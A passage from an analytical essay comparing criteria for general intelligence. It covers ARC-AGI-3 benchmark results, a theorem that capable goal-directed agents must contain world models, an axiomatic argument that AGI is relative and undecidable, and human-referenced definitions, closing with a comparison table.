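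One result from the launch resembles our test case. Researchers wrapped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in software built by hand for a game they knew. The system scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. By Chollet's definition, the high score mostly reflected the builders' knowledge, as testing on a single new game showed.

Without such help, the best score by a leading model in March was 0.37 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent, in a set-up that lets a model keep notes from one step to the next. An agent would get that score if it solved every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline player, or if it matched the baseline on levels that carry 62.7 per cent of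 the weight and failed the rest.

The results of the annual contest came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter from its provider. The winning contest entry, which had to run offline, scored 72.56 per cent. On the older ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85 per cent and the best reached 91.25 per cent, while the previous year's winner scored 24.03 per cent.

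So the best systems can now learn games of this type with as few actions as a capable first-time player. This is evidence of the skill that Chollet wanted to measure, and anyone who expected the test to expose a lasting inability was wrong. But the score counts only actions in the game, not the computation between them or anything the model learned in training, whereas his definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience.

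Preparing for a benchmark seems to raise scores on it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It also did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results would be expected if some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice on similar games, but they don't establish what Anthropic trained on.

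The software around a model also affects its score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a model scored 7.8 per cent in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported 38.3 per cent for the same model when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the benchmark. That seems right, since an agent that forgets why it acted can hardly learn from the outcome, and a test of learning should cover memory.

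The remaining objection is that nobody can quantify what a large model already knows. Chollet's formal version expresses prior knowledge and difficulty as lengths of programs, so, like the Legg–Hutter score, it is incomputable and depends on the choice of universal machine. The practical reply is to test people and machines on secret tasks in a format that none of them has seen. This works only for a while. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from nearly zero to full marks in about nine months, so anyone who wants to keep measuring learning has to keep inventing new kinds of task.

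### Failure rates on every goal up to a given depth

The definitions so far add up or average an agent's results. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead requires an agent to do reasonably well on every goal in a large but finite class. It proves that any such agent must have learned how its environment works.

Their environment has finitely many states and actions. The agent can see which state it is in, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "fetch the key, then open the door", and the agent must meet each subgoal now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

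An agent $\pi$ meets the criterion with failure rate $\delta$ and depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$,

$$P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\text{ achieves }\psi).$$

With $\delta=0.1$, the agent achieves each goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible policy would. An impossible goal does not count against it, because the right-hand side is then zero. The definition doesn't involve a universal machine, a prior or a limit.

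The theorem concerns deterministic agents with $n>1$. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ for every such probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with a probability that we don't know. We proceed as follows:

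1. Give the robot this goal: "Either turn left now, and then let the door open at most $k$ times in your next 100 pushes, or turn right now, and then let it open more than $k$ times."
2. Note whether it turns left or right. After that move it can do nothing to influence the count, so the move shows which result it treats as more likely.
3. Repeat this for every $k$ from 0 to 100.
4. Find the first $k$ at which the robot turns left, and divide it by 100.

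If the true probability is 0.3, the optimal robot first turns left at $k=30$, since 30 openings or fewer is slightly more likely than not. A robot with $\delta=0.1$ must also switch at 30, because at every other $k$, choosing the less likely alternative would exceed its allowed failure rate. With $\delta=0.5$, the switch can come anywhere from 28 to 32. So even when a robot often fails, its switching point gives the probability to within 0.02.

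The general bound is looser because it has to cover every case. For a transition with a true probability of one half, it allows these errors:

| Depth $n$ | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The value of 0.71 is useless, since guessing one half is off by at most 0.5. The bound depends on depth and failure rate only through the product $(n-1)(1-\delta)$. For the theorem to guarantee an equally accurate model, an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy must therefore reach about nine times the depth of one that succeeds nine tenths as often. The bound is weak for rare events. At depth 101 and $\delta=0.1$, it allows an error of about 0.005 for a transition whose probability is 0.001, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

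The result requires an agent that plans ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step even though its choices give no useful information about the probabilities. Such choices show at most which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that a low average failure rate may be enough in practice. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves theorems of this kind for agents with low average regret (a small average shortfall from the best possible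 result).

#### The specialist and the learner

The specialist fails this criterion even if chess against a fixed opponent is its whole environment. We could ask it to move its king to the far side of the board and then lose, and it would still try to win. It never succeeds on some goals, so $\delta$ is 1. This seems right, because the specialist can do only one thing even in chess.

The learner's case is harder. The definition covers one fixed environment, but we can treat the ten games as a single environment with a menu from which the agent may start any of them. The learner fails the criterion before it has practised. Suppose the environment contains a safe with a 20-digit code, and the goal is to open it within 25 steps. (A chain of "next" subgoals can express that deadline.) The best possible policy for this environment enters the code, but an agent that has not yet found the code has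 one chance in $10^{20}$ of opening the safe in time. The criterion therefore measures what an agent can do once it knows its environment, but not how quickly it learned.

If, after practice, the learner reaches each goal at least 40 per cent as often as the best policy, then $\delta$ is 0.6, and at depth 101 the theorem guarantees a model accurate to within 0.11. But one goal at which it never succeeds would bring $\delta$ back to 1. Nobody could check every goal, because a formula in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives about $2^{2^{1000}}$ goals of depth 10 in the 20-state environment. A tester has to rely on a sample, or on the $n$ goals that the proof uses.

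Depth is also different from difficulty. "Eventually win" has a depth of 1 in both noughts and crosses and chess. As with Goertzel's contexts, the number also depends partly on how someone has divided up the world. If the designer's description of states includes a plan's progress, several subgoals can become one.

#### Chance, hidden states and deadlines

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to decide between turning left and right always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. When $\delta$ is below one half, the error still shrinks at the rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that for deterministic agents they give a better rate, of order $(\log n)/n$. The agent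 then has to be competent on far fewer goals, but at depth 10 in the same environment there are still about $2^{2000}$ of them, too many to test one by one.

Another extension covers environments in which the agent cannot see the state it is in, and even applies to an agent that sees nothing at all. Cifuentes explains this surprising result by noting that the agent only has to get its first move right. After that, it can satisfy the goals in the proof just as well by moving at random, because they have no deadline and it will eventually push the door a hundred times. The goals also refer to states that the agent cannot observe, so it may achieve one without knowing. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

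This weakens the theorem's connection with competence. A robot could know every probability exactly, make the correct first move each time and then wander at random, taking a million years to finish. The full criterion excludes such a robot, at least for deadlines of up to $n$ steps, but the proof doesn't use goals with deadlines. Cifuentes suggests that a version with a penalty for delay might be false.

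Related work brings the result closer to an agent that has to learn. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know*, under partial observability an agent with low average regret on certain bets about the future must have a memory that separates histories with different prospects. If it confuses two such histories, it loses bets it could have won. However, single bets are not enough to recover the agent's full predictive state, even if the agent is optimal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent is told its task. An agent that sees only its own history has to store what it knows about the task in memory, as the learner must when it starts an unfamiliar game.

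Like the Legg–Hutter score, these theorems put no limit on computing time. The criterion still addresses the complaint about guarantees that hold only in the limit better than any universal guarantee does, because it sets a definite requirement at depth 10 or 100, with no unknown constant, that an agent either meets or fails.

### Is generality relative and undecidable?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be a property of an agent by itself. The paper defines it relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. To qualify, an agent must satisfy nine axioms. Breadth, for example, requires it to reach a given standard on all but a small share of tasks, and transfer requires earlier tasks to help with later ones. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

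1. Whether an agent satisfies the axioms depends on the distribution of tasks.
2. If the agent fails at anything, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make it violate an axiom.
3. No program can decide correctly, for every agent, whether it satisfies the axioms.
4. So a claim that a system is generally intelligent has no meaning until someone specifies the distribution and the budget, and no system can certify its own generality.

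Premise 1 is true, though the paper's proof has a gap. The proof compares a distribution that always supplies a task the agent does well with one that always supplies a task it does badly. This is enough for the breadth axiom, but a chess program that is always given chess still fails the transfer axiom, because earlier games don't improve its play. Completing the proof requires an agent that satisfies all nine axioms on some distribution and fails at some other task, as any realistic candidate would.

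The premise is also less sceptical than it sounds, because a relative claim can be meaningful, as when an engineer rates a bridge for a certain load. Russell and Subramanian made the environments and their probabilities explicit in 1995, while the criterion of Richens and colleagues needs a class of goals but no distribution over them. Majumdar rejects worst-case criteria because one adversarial task can ruin any agent's score. That objection is much weaker against a criterion that compares the agent with the best possible policy, since an impossible task then doesn't lower the agent's score.

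Premise 2 contradicts the paper's own theorem, which requires a shift larger than the share of failures that the breadth axiom permits. Suppose the axiom permits failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the agent fails on 2 per cent. Moving 1 per cent of the probability onto a task that the agent fails raises its failure rate to about 3 per cent, which the axiom still permits. The shift has to exceed about 3.1 per cent to violate the axiom. An arbitrarily small shift can do so only if the agent already fails as often as the axiom permits. A further theorem, on the impossibility of universal robustness, has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the robustness axiom permits no failures, and the axiom explicitly allows some.

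The proof of Premise 3 uses Rice's theorem. By that theorem, no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what a program computes for every possible program. But the theorem covers programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have a budget. If an agent must stop within a billion steps, a tester can run it and see what it does. If the list of tasks is finite and the tasks also have time limits, the tester can settle the question by running the agent on all of them. If the list is infinite, the tester can leave out tasks with a combined probability of one in a million, which leaves doubt only about agents that score within about a millionth of a threshold.

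The main obstacle is the amount of testing required, and sampling reduces it. If an agent fails on 2 per cent of tasks, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 failures, give or take four or five. The breadth axiom's limit of 5 per cent corresponds to 50 failures, so the tester can be confident that the agent meets the axiom. The tester does need to be able to draw tasks from the right distribution. Majumdar's warning applies here, because a high benchmark score supports a claim only about tasks like those in the benchmark.

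Even if the general question were undecidable, it might still be answerable in particular cases. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but programmers often prove that their own programs do. A self-improving system that accepts only proven improvements, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, would miss improvements it could not prove, but Rice's theorem would not rule out such a system.

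### Comparison with people

Many definitions use human abilities as the standard instead of choosing a task distribution. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, an AI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues (2024) rate systems by both performance and breadth. Bakshi reports that they rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging AGI", below "Competent AGI". Their scheme also separates narrow systems from general ones. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize this separation for making generality binary.

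These definitions are easy to apply because psychologists already have tests for many abilities, with results from large numbers of people. The specialist would fail nearly all such tests. The learner would do better if the tests included learning new rules, but ten board games are a small part of what an educated adult can do.

Combining the results is less straightforward. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average hides uneven abilities. It proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$. For scores $a_1,\dots,a_N$, such an average has the form

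$$M_p=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose one system scores 50 on each of ten abilities, while another scores 90 on five and 10 on the other five. With $p=1$, which gives the ordinary average, both get 50. As $p$ approaches 0, the uneven system's result falls to 30, and at $p=-1$ it is 18, while the even system stays at 50. The paper recommends looking at the whole range of exponents and using the area under the curve as a summary. This deals with the flaw that lets a specialist beat a generalist on the Legg–Hutter score, but someone still has to decide which abilities to test and how finely to divide them.

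Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues object to using humans as the standard for generality. They argue that evolution made people good at a limited set of tasks, and that we overlook the rest because we can't do them. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but ordinary software plays far better, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. A definition that equates generality with human ability would then be inconsistent.

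Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny part of the possible problems. Hassabis means what a system could learn eventually, while Goldfeder and colleagues mean what it can learn in practice, which is the same difference that separated the slow universal learner from the program with fifty games. The second meaning is the relevant one for a bounded agent, but it doesn't imply that people are narrow. A person can learn medicine, plumbing and chess within one lifetime, and any criterion that counts how much an agent can learn should include this, even though other tasks exist.

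Their own proposal is an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach. The word "important" then determines which tasks count, as a task distribution would. They also use a no-free-lunch theorem to dismiss the Legg–Hutter score as unachievable, but that theorem assumes all problems are weighted equally, which is not true of the score.

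### The criteria compared

The table applies the four requirements to each criterion. All of the criteria can be applied to a finite agent in some form, so "Finite agents" refers to whether a criterion accounts for limited time and computation. The column of choices lists what a tester must decide before comparing two agents.

| Criterion | Learner above specialist? | Finite agents | Choices that affect the verdict | Measurement |
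|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | Usually, but some machines reverse it | Ignores computation | Universal machine | Estimates from random programs |
| Capability and generality (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | Yes, if read together | Ignores computation unless tasks have time limits | Measure of difficulty | A few dozen tasks |
| Efficient pragmatic general intelligence (Goertzel) | Not always, because cheap agents gain too much | Counts resources | Weights and unit of resources | Possible for a stated set of tasks |
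| Intellectual breadth (Goertzel) | Yes, but it ignores level | Counts resources | Weights and division into contexts | Possible for a stated set of tasks |
| Adaptation under scarcity (Wang) | Yes | Part of the definition | What counts as adaptation | None proposed in the definition |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Yes | Counts experience | Tasks and measure of prior knowledge | Partial, with new tasks |
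| Bounded failure up to depth $n$ (Richens and colleagues) | Only after the learner has practised | Finite depth, unlimited computation | States, actions, $n$ and $\delta$ | Possible in small environments |
| Nine axioms (Majumdar) | Yes, with varied tasks and modest thresholds | Explicit budget | Task distribution, thresholds and budget | By sampling |
| Human-referenced definitions | Yes, if the tests are broad | Time limits in the tests | Abilities, reference group and type of average | Existing tests |
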